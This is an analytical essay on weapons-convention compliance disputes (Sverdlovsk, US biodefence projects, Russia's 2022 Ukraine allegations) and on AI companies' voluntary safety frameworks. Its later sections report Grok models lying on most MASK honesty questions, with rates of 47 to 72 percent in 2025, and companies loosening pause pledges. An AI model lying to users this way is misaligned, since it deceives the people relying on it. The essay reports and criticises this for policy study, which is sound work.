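In October 2026 Russia faced questions about a death that recalled Sverdlovsk, although they did not involve a weapons allegation. A worker at the Irkutsk anti-plague institute in Siberia died of severe pneumonia on 2 October, and media reports suggested that she had caught plague in the laboratory. Such institutes once supported the Soviet weapons programme as well as preventing outbreaks, according to Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) asked Russia to verify the reports, and the United States sent a formal diplomatic complaint (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response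 to suspected death*, 2026).

This time Moscow answered within days. It told the WHO there had been no laboratory accident and that tests on the worker and her contacts had found no high-threat germs. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026) reported that Russia had finished checking all her contacts by 8 October. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) found no evidence of continuing spread but described the lack of a confirmed diagnosis as a key uncertainty. Russia answered much faster than the Soviet Union had in 1979, and through an established health channel, but the test results still came from Russia itself.

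### Whether false declarations have any value

There is a strong case that the Soviet declarations were worthless. Emigrants, satellites, intercepted messages and defectors exposed the programme, and there is no sign that a CBM return helped. The Soviet Union faced no penalty at the time for lying on the forms, because outsiders had no way to check them. The meat story arguably did harm, since it gave a respected scientist reason to defend the Soviet account before the Senate.

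Defenders of declarations can argue that a false statement puts a claim on record that later evidence can disprove. Sverdlovsk partly supports this. The Soviet government had blamed tainted meat, so Meselson's team could show that the explanation was wrong rather than merely suspicious. His earlier support for the meat explanation probably made his reversal more convincing. But the proof depended on access that Moscow granted only after Yeltsin had confessed, and it did more to establish what had happened than to stop the programme.

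The returns from 1987 to 1991 were much less useful as a record, because they omitted the programme and so contained no particular statement to disprove. Russia's 1992 return admitted past offensive work in writing, and within months Britain and the United States had obtained a Russian promise to clarify it. That promise gave them a basis for further questions, though it did not make Russia answer them.

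Outsiders are therefore most likely to detect a false declaration when it makes a specific claim about something they can see for themselves. Sergiev Posad-6 could test this. If the new buildings open as high-security laboratories and Russia leaves them out of its return, any other party could compare the return with published images, without waiting for a defector. If Russia lists them as defensive, other governments will still have to decide whether to believe it.

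## Biodefence under suspicion: the American projects of 2001 and the Ukraine laboratories of 2022

The doubts about Russia's new laboratories at Sergiev Posad also apply to American work. In 2001 journalists revealed biodefence projects that the United States had left out of its declarations. In 2022 Russia used the convention's procedures to demand answers about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The United States called the secret projects defensive and the work in Ukraine peaceful, and nobody had the authority to rule on either claim.

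### Three secret projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, described three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a partial model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, because it feared that sellers were offering the real one abroad. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to show how easily others could do so. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still planning the third, which would re-create a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal and test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers worked against it. Russia had not supplied a sample of the strain.

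Each project had a plausible defensive purpose, but together they followed the main steps a state would take to build an arsenal. The White House did not know the projects' full extent, and the Pentagon had not told it about the factory. Some officials admitted to the reporters that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same.

CIA lawyers approved the bomb model because its purpose was defensive. White House staff learned of the work only after it had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found the model legal. When the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about whether it was legal and could not agree. One State Department official held that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

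The disagreement came from the wording of Article I. Whether a state may hold a germ or toxin depends on its purpose, but Article I separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". *Biological Threat Assessment*, a 2004 article by Tucker, reports that several international lawyers read this second ban as unconditional. Otherwise, they argued, a state could collect every component of a weapon and call it defence. The government could answer that the second ban also mentions purpose, and that a replica built for testing is not meant for hostile use. But the Soviet designers of the original did mean it for hostile use, and the wording does not settle whose purpose counts.

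Former officials disagreed too. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the Times that the research was "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, once the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

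### Why the declarations left them out

The CBM forms have a section for national biodefence programmes, and the United States had long presented its returns as a model for other countries. Tucker writes that the Bush administration, in justifying the omissions, seemed to imply that the declarations covered only Defense Department work. That would justify omitting the CIA's bomb model but not the Nevada factory, which belonged to a Pentagon agency. The anthrax plan also belonged to the Pentagon, but officials could argue that there was nothing to declare because nobody had yet made the strain.

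Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, defended the secrecy more directly on the day of the report. At a briefing published in International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), she argued that hostile countries should know as little as possible about American defences. But when a reporter asked whether the article had threatened the country, she replied that the published details had not harmed the programme. Her answer weakens the argument for leaving the projects off the forms, because a form could have given less detail than the newspaper did.

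Officials had told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the verification protocol that summer. Clarke denied any connection, but a moment later she said one of the protocol's faults was that it would have exposed information about American biodefence.

Tucker mainly criticises Washington for applying a double standard. If Iran had run the same projects in secret, he argues, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the convention. Raymond Zilinskas, a weapons specialist quoted in The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"*, thought the research would have been permissible if the government had done it openly and declared it. On this view, the failure to declare the research did more damage than the experiments, because declaring it would have let the government give its reasons before anyone accused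 it.

Tucker calls the wider problem a "biological security dilemma". A government can't reliably judge a rival's intentions, so it reacts to the rival's capabilities. One country's defensive work can therefore prompt others to start similar programmes, some of which may eventually turn offensive. Classifying the research keeps useful knowledge from terrorists but makes other governments more suspicious. The dilemma can arise even when everyone is honest, because a foreign analyst may fear a project that an American scientist sincerely calls defensive.

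Foreign governments said little in public. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as biodefence. Leonard predicted that arguable violations would not become a big issue unless some country took them up "for rather extraneous reasons". The attacks of 11 September came a week after the Times report, followed by the letters containing anthrax.

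### What changed after 2001

The United States did not give up this kind of research after the exposure. The CIA had already ended the bomb project in 2000, but Clarke said the Pentagon planned to go ahead with the anthrax strain after more legal reviews and briefings to Congress. The Times had reported that final approval was still pending, so the article may not have caused any delay. Civilian biodefence funding then grew from $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks to about $7.6 billion requested for 2005. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered an assessment of new biological threats every two years.

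Internal review changed more, though unevenly. The Pentagon already had a review system, based on a directive from January 2001, eight months before the Times report. The new Department of Homeland Security, which took on much of the threat assessment, set up stricter checks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), the department kept its compliance office separate from its research managers and reviewed every project at its new biodefence centre before work began.

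In February 2008, officials and outside experts met in Washington to compare how five countries checked their own biodefence work. The table draws on the meeting's report, *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009).

| Programme | Who checks compliance | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | Compliance office and a group of senior officials | Before work starts; each project needs approval |
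| US Department of Defense | Its component agencies, with a central treaty manager | Projects start unless someone stops them; central review comes afterwards |
| US intelligence agencies | System still under development | Undecided |
| Canadian defence ministry | Three outside experts with security clearance | Yearly audit, including classified projects |
| German armed forces | No formal treaty review, but no classified research either | Budget and scientific review before funding |

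More than six years after the Times report, the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, still had no finished review system. Each American agency also reviewed its own projects. Tucker argues that an agency should not judge its own compliance, because its lawyers may be pressured to find loopholes for projects it wants. The Department of Homeland Security's system still had this conflict of interest, because the department's own secretary decided the hardest cases.

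Canada came closest to independent checking. Its committee could talk privately to researchers and published a yearly report on the unclassified work. But the defence ministry and the chief of the armed forces chose its chair, who picked the other members.

The United States also became more open with its declarations, though slowly, and by 2023 it was submitting both a public and a restricted version. In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, promised that the Obama administration would "work toward" posting future declarations on the convention's public website (Tauscher 2009, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*). She presented the promise as a gesture of transparency by a new administration. It came eight years after the Times report, so it is weak evidence that the report had an effect. In the same speech she ruled out reviving the verification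 protocol, arguing that a state could easily hide a weapons programme within legitimate research.

### Russia's questions about Ukraine

Russia had accused the United States of illegal biological work in Ukraine for about a decade before it invaded in February 2022. It then escalated the accusations, raising them repeatedly at the UN Security Council that spring. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) calls them a disinformation campaign. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine.

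On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note with its questions. The Americans replied ten days later and afterwards complained that the note contained no real questions, only assertions. Russia considered the reply insubstantial and on 29 June requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V. The only previous such meeting was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops.

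Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, the fullest account of the 2022 dispute, lists four points in Russia's case:

- American money had gone to Ukrainian laboratories through the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which Russia said broke the convention.
- The laboratories kept germs that, in Russia's view, had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.
- An American patent described a device that Russia said could have military uses.
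- A Turkish-made drone could carry spraying equipment.

The funding was no secret. It was based on a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry, which Russia cited in its written questions. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had also run the Nevada factory project, so a suspicious government had some reason to ask what the agency was funding. But military funding alone does not make research offensive. American diplomats pointed out that Russia had taken part in the same kind of cooperation for nearly two decades.

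The parties met in private from 5 to 9 September. Ukraine and the United States responded to Russia's claims with presentations and technical papers on the first two days. Britain contributed a technical analysis of Russia's evidence. The parties kept no summary records, but any state could publish its papers, and more than 70 are available. The 1997 meeting had left only a procedural report and a follow-up letter.

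The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that the parties welcomed the efforts of Russia, Ukraine and the United States to clarify their positions, but that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. Because all three governments took part in that decision, the meeting could neither uphold nor reject the accusations.

The press reported that 35 states supported the United States and seven supported Russia. Lentzos read the published statements and found a larger gap. Her count, below, excludes Ukraine and the United States.

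| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and said that questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the convention and its procedure without taking a side | 12 |
| Attended but published no view | 25 |

China helped Russia more than the others in the group of eight did. It attached its own list of questions to its statement, called on the United States to answer more fully, and supported taking the matter further, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking the convention.

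### The Security Council vote

In late October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before. Its 310-page dossier contained the same information Russia had given the parties in September. Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence.

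The Council voted on 2 November. China and Russia voted for the draft, France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

In the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), China's ambassador, Geng Shuang, explained his country's vote by saying that the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions. He called the request for an investigation "reasonable and legitimate" and argued that a fair inquiry would help uphold the convention. He also called for new negotiations on a verification protocol. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) still described verification as the most effective way to ensure compliance.

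The abstaining states had different reasons. Mexico was willing in principle for the Council to use Article VI, but thought Russia had not supplied the credible evidence the article requires. It added that "no State can be judge and jury", and that nobody could complete such an inquiry in 28 days. Norway reviewed Russia's documents and concluded that they strongly suggested peaceful cooperation, but abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for future complaints made in good faith.

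Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. The record does not quite support a number that high. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates gave mainly procedural reasons for abstaining, and Ghana wanted the relevant institutions to assess Ukraine's programmes further. Gabon had said six days before the vote that the Council should set up an investigation. The vote shows that Russia failed to persuade the Council, but not that every abstaining state was satisfied with the American and Ukrainian answers.

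### When nobody can judge the answer

In 2001 the United States gave a partial explanation, and only after a newspaper had exposed the work. In 2022 it and Ukraine answered Russia's allegations at length before 89 parties. Neither case produced an official finding or obliged any laboratory to change its work. After the vote, Russia's representative said its questions still stood, and Russia was repeating the allegations in 2026. A government could reasonably conclude that the formal result would be the same whether it explained its work or refused to.

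This also makes the right to demand reasons easy to abuse. Russia could present its claims to the parties and then to the Council without new evidence, and it faced no formal penalty when they failed. Lentzos notes that nothing prevents it from doing so again. Kenya warned the Council that mistrust of international cooperation on biological research would harm public health. Each weak complaint may also make governments less willing to take the next one seriously, even if that one is honest.

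The 2022 procedure did, however, allow most of the states that spoke to form a view and explain it, because they heard both sides and had documents to examine. The positions of Russia's friends are better evidence of this than the rejections by Western governments, which were to be expected during the war. Syria, which Russia had defended for years in disputes over chemical weapons, offered only mild support. Iran endorsed Russia's right to call the meeting but did not join the statement declaring that questions remained. An explanation can therefore affect a country's reputation even if no one can rule on it.

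That benefit has limits. Fewer than half of the convention's parties attended, and a single European Union statement covered 35 of the 42 states that rejected Russia's claims. The procedure also tested Russia's evidence much more thoroughly than it tested the laboratories. Russia failed because its documents were unconvincing, but a state with a real weapons programme might have given equally polished presentations. The Soviet Union had such a programme in 1988, when its account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak persuaded even Meselson.

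Several Council members, including Brazil and India, joined China in arguing that the dispute showed the need for binding verification. Inspectors might have made a finding in favour of Ukraine and the United States, which the meeting could not do. A clean inspection would not have answered the American objection that weapons work is easy to hide, but other governments would have learned more from it than from the accused states' own presentations.

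## Voluntary safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, with xAI and Google as test cases

In the disputes over biological weapons, the accused state controlled most of the evidence about itself. Frontier AI companies publish much more. Many release a framework that sets limits and a report of test results with each new model, so outsiders can sometimes compare the two. The comparison was unusually easy in August 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit on how often its models could lie in a particular test and six days later reported a result for a new model far over that limit.

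### What the companies promised in Seoul

xAI had promised to publish a framework at an international AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave them almost nine months.

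Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk down. Because this promise concerns conduct, the commitments go further than a duty to explain. But each company sets its own thresholds and so decides how strict its promise is.

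The commitments also require companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry them out, but a company may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate". Nobody reviews a signatory's decision to withhold. A British ministry must make a similar judgement about the public interest when it refuses a freedom of information request, but the person who asked can appeal.

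Two other passages give companies leeway. Companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly. The commitments also cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a smaller signatory could argue that it has no model that requires a framework.

### Who published a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts three of the original 16 signatories that already had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three frameworks were therefore not a result of the Seoul summit. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, bringing the total to 20, according to MLex (2025).

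The table is based on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025.

| What the signatory published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework by about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 11 |
| A draft by the deadline, and a full framework six months later | xAI | 1 |
| A related document that is not a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
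| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, but none of the eight other signatories had published one by the end of the year.

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none. It also recommended that Mistral, the leading European developer, publish a full one. The index does not cover the other four silent signatories, so slightly more than 12 of the 20 signatories may have had a framework by late 2026.

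DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, have no published framework either, but they never signed the commitments and so broke no promise. The panel thought that the Chinese companies mostly deferred to their government's rules, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Companies that already answer to regulators at home may see little reason to explain themselves to foreigners.

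A company's silence can also have an innocent explanation. Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it was hardly a frontier developer by the time the framework was due. Mistral doesn't have this excuse, because it continues to train and release large models.

The index also suggests that a published framework may be little better than none. For safety frameworks, xAI received a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one, received a D minus.

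### The earlier promises to the White House

The Seoul commitments followed a set of promises that seven AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises cover eight subjects, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what models can do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

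In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

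The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some commitments made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. Some questions are hard to answer with yes or no, such as whether a company "empowers" its safety teams.

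The study therefore measures what the companies reported rather than what they did, and it doesn't cover what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing that describes what they did about each promise, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Outsiders can at least grade the Seoul frameworks, because they are specific documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the 12 published ones against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on each criterion and gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

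Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
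| Treatment: safeguards against known risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the two columns weakens the argument that better commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already made each of them. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without any new science. Yet the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. In the fourth row, even the best answers on measuring risk fall well short of the standard, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

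The wording was often too loose to test. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often did not name who would make the final decision. Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several companies judged their risk by comparing themselves with competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

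Some companies had also weakened their frameworks over time without giving clear reasons, although the Seoul text requires them to explain changes. The strongest promise was to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, and the Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped it. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition the Seoul text does not contain.

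The scores have limitations. The standard comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the grading study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. More importantly, Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, while a precise limit earns credit whether or not the company respects it.

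### Why outsiders can't tell who complies

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher, summarizes the findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work, because outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply. More than 100 experts guided the report, which assesses the scientific evidence. Gallagher's article also draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them.

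Gallagher's article suggests that assessment is difficult because a company writes the rule, runs the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold, and interprets any ambiguous wording. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI defended a disputed release by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous, and no independent body could settle the matter before the model was released.

Outside audits would solve only part of this problem. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework, but a company that wrote an undemanding framework can pass easily. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a separate board supervised by a government regulator writes the standards that auditors apply, but AI has no equivalent board.

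The pressure to loosen promises was also predictable. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training expect a return. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only the direction of change, and individual cases are needed to see whether a promise had any effect before the company abandoned it.

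### xAI's limit on lying

The first version of xAI's safety framework (xAI, 2025), dated 10 February 2025, technically met the Seoul deadline, but it was a draft, it applied only to future models "not currently in development", and most of its limits were placeholders. The limit for dishonesty was "X%", with 50 percent as an example. xAI promised an updated version within three months but missed that deadline, Dataconomy reported in May.

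In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that this conflicted with the Seoul commitments, which the company had signed, and received no answer when it asked whether a report existed.

On 20 August xAI (2025) finally published a full framework, with two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Outsiders could check only the second condition, because the biology and chemistry questions were internal.

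MASK contains 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies, without penalizing it for being wrong. The tester first records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks in a neutral setting what it believes. If its beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie.

The August framework also dropped the February draft's proposed maximum scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, such as 15 percent on a test of practical virology. It limited only what a model would answer. In September xAI reported that its Grok 4 Fast model scored 54.5 percent on the text part of that virology test with its safeguards removed. The draft did not specify whether safeguards should be on or off during testing, so this score might not have breached the proposed limit. But the change let xAI release models with any amount of dangerous knowledge,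 as long as they refused to share it.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reported that the company's new programming model lied on 71.9 percent of the MASK questions. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training teaches the model to answer any question that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited.

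The explanation has two weaknesses. The limit contained no exception for programming models, and xAI wrote in the card that customers could use the model for general chat, which it gave as its reason for running the safety tests. The card did not mention the limit. Gallagher adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a programming agent, which acts on a user's files, than in a chatbot. xAI's February draft had allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed a bad result on one test, but the company did not make that argument for this model.

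*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the limit itself, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of an AI system causing a catastrophe through aims of its own. If so, a model under the limit would not have been much safer. The breach still matters as evidence about whether xAI keeps its promises, because xAI chose the test and set a generous limit.

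To its credit, xAI published the result. It could have skipped the honesty test for a programming model, as it skipped several other tests, and nobody outside the company would have known that the model was over the limit.

The next breach involved a general-purpose model, so the excuse about programming was no longer available. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from 19 September, reports a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it did not. This card does not mention the limit either.

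The card also conflicts with the framework, in which xAI had written in August that it instructs its models directly not to deceive users. In September it acknowledged that the instructions it gave Grok 4 Fast contained no explicit warning against deception. Adding one would have cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent, though the faster mode would still have been over the limit. xAI left this simple safeguard to developers, recommending that those who cared about truthfulness add it themselves.

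| Model | Date of report | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
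| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | No result | None |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded MASK |

The figures for Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, which reported that the model was less honest than Grok 4. With reasoning, it came in one point under the 50 percent limit. xAI may have worked to stay below that limit, but it has not published anything to show this.

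In December 2025 xAI revised the framework to comply with California's SB 53 but kept the one-in-two limit (xAI, 2025). The rule already had a more basic weakness, since xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying what safeguards a breach would trigger, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted.

The results since then are much better, but the test has changed too. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the single-agent version scored 27 percent on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI compared this with 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure it had reported on the earlier version of the test. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI compared results from two different tests. xAI also released a multi-agent version but gave no result for it, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions.

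There is some sign of a change in conduct. xAI described a training method that penalises deception and other harmful tendencies, which could explain part of the improvement. But the company suggested that the model might simply have become better at following instructions.

On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework and dropped its numerical limits on lying and on restricted biology and chemistry questions. It gave no public reason for dropping them. The new version refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming them, and xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Relying on judgement is defensible, since a single score can mislead in either direction, but a reader could not have identified the breaches of 2025 using the new framework.

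Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent. xAI had regraded the test so that answers in which the model was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lies. This was reasonable because some of the original questions ask a model to play a part. But xAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so the figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones. xAI described the result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

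xAI's reporting has improved since Grok 4 came out with no safety report at all. The evidence on conduct is thinner. Nothing it has published shows that it delayed, withheld or altered a model because of the MASK limit, and after two breaches it removed the limit.

### Google and the question of when a report is due

The disputes over Google are about timing and definitions. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. A short model card followed about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

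The Seoul commitments do not settle whether this was a breach. Signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but the text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still fulfilled the promise. However, anyone could already use the model by the time the report came out, which was too late to help outsiders who wanted to object before the release.

In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google said that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.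 This reply defended Google's testing, but the letter was mainly about when the company would publish the results.

A second dispute began on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

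According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update and had a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

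This is an inference from the timing, and Google's first answer contradicts it. The test scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Gallagher compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro rather than with the previous Deep Think, which probably exaggerates the improvement from the update. And a model can become much better at abstract puzzles without becoming more dangerous.

Google's two answers are still hard to reconcile. If the old evaluations covered Deep Think, it is unclear why the company ran new ones. If the new ones were necessary, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model but failed to report properly, since outsiders had to ask twice to learn that it had done so and did not see the results.

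Neither dispute led to a visible change in a Google model or its release date. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a model card at launch, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. Google also extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company. Over the same period, Google weakened its pledge to pause, and the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

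The institute's reviewers asked Google to make its thresholds measurable. Google's promise about updates is not measurable either, because only Google decides whether an increase in performance is "material". The Midas Project could therefore only dispute Google's interpretation of that word, whereas xAI's critics could compare 71.9 percent with a limit of 50 percent.

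## Anthropic: rewriting the promise and submitting to outside review

xAI gave no public reason for dropping its numerical limit on lying. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also withdrew the central promise of its safety framework, but it published a long justification. It later let outside evaluators compare one of its risk reports with internal data.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised publicly that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

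Anthropic promised to test its models for particular dangerous abilities and, if a model reached a capability threshold, to apply a matching set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

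The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards, which no law required, included classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and tighter security for the model's weights.

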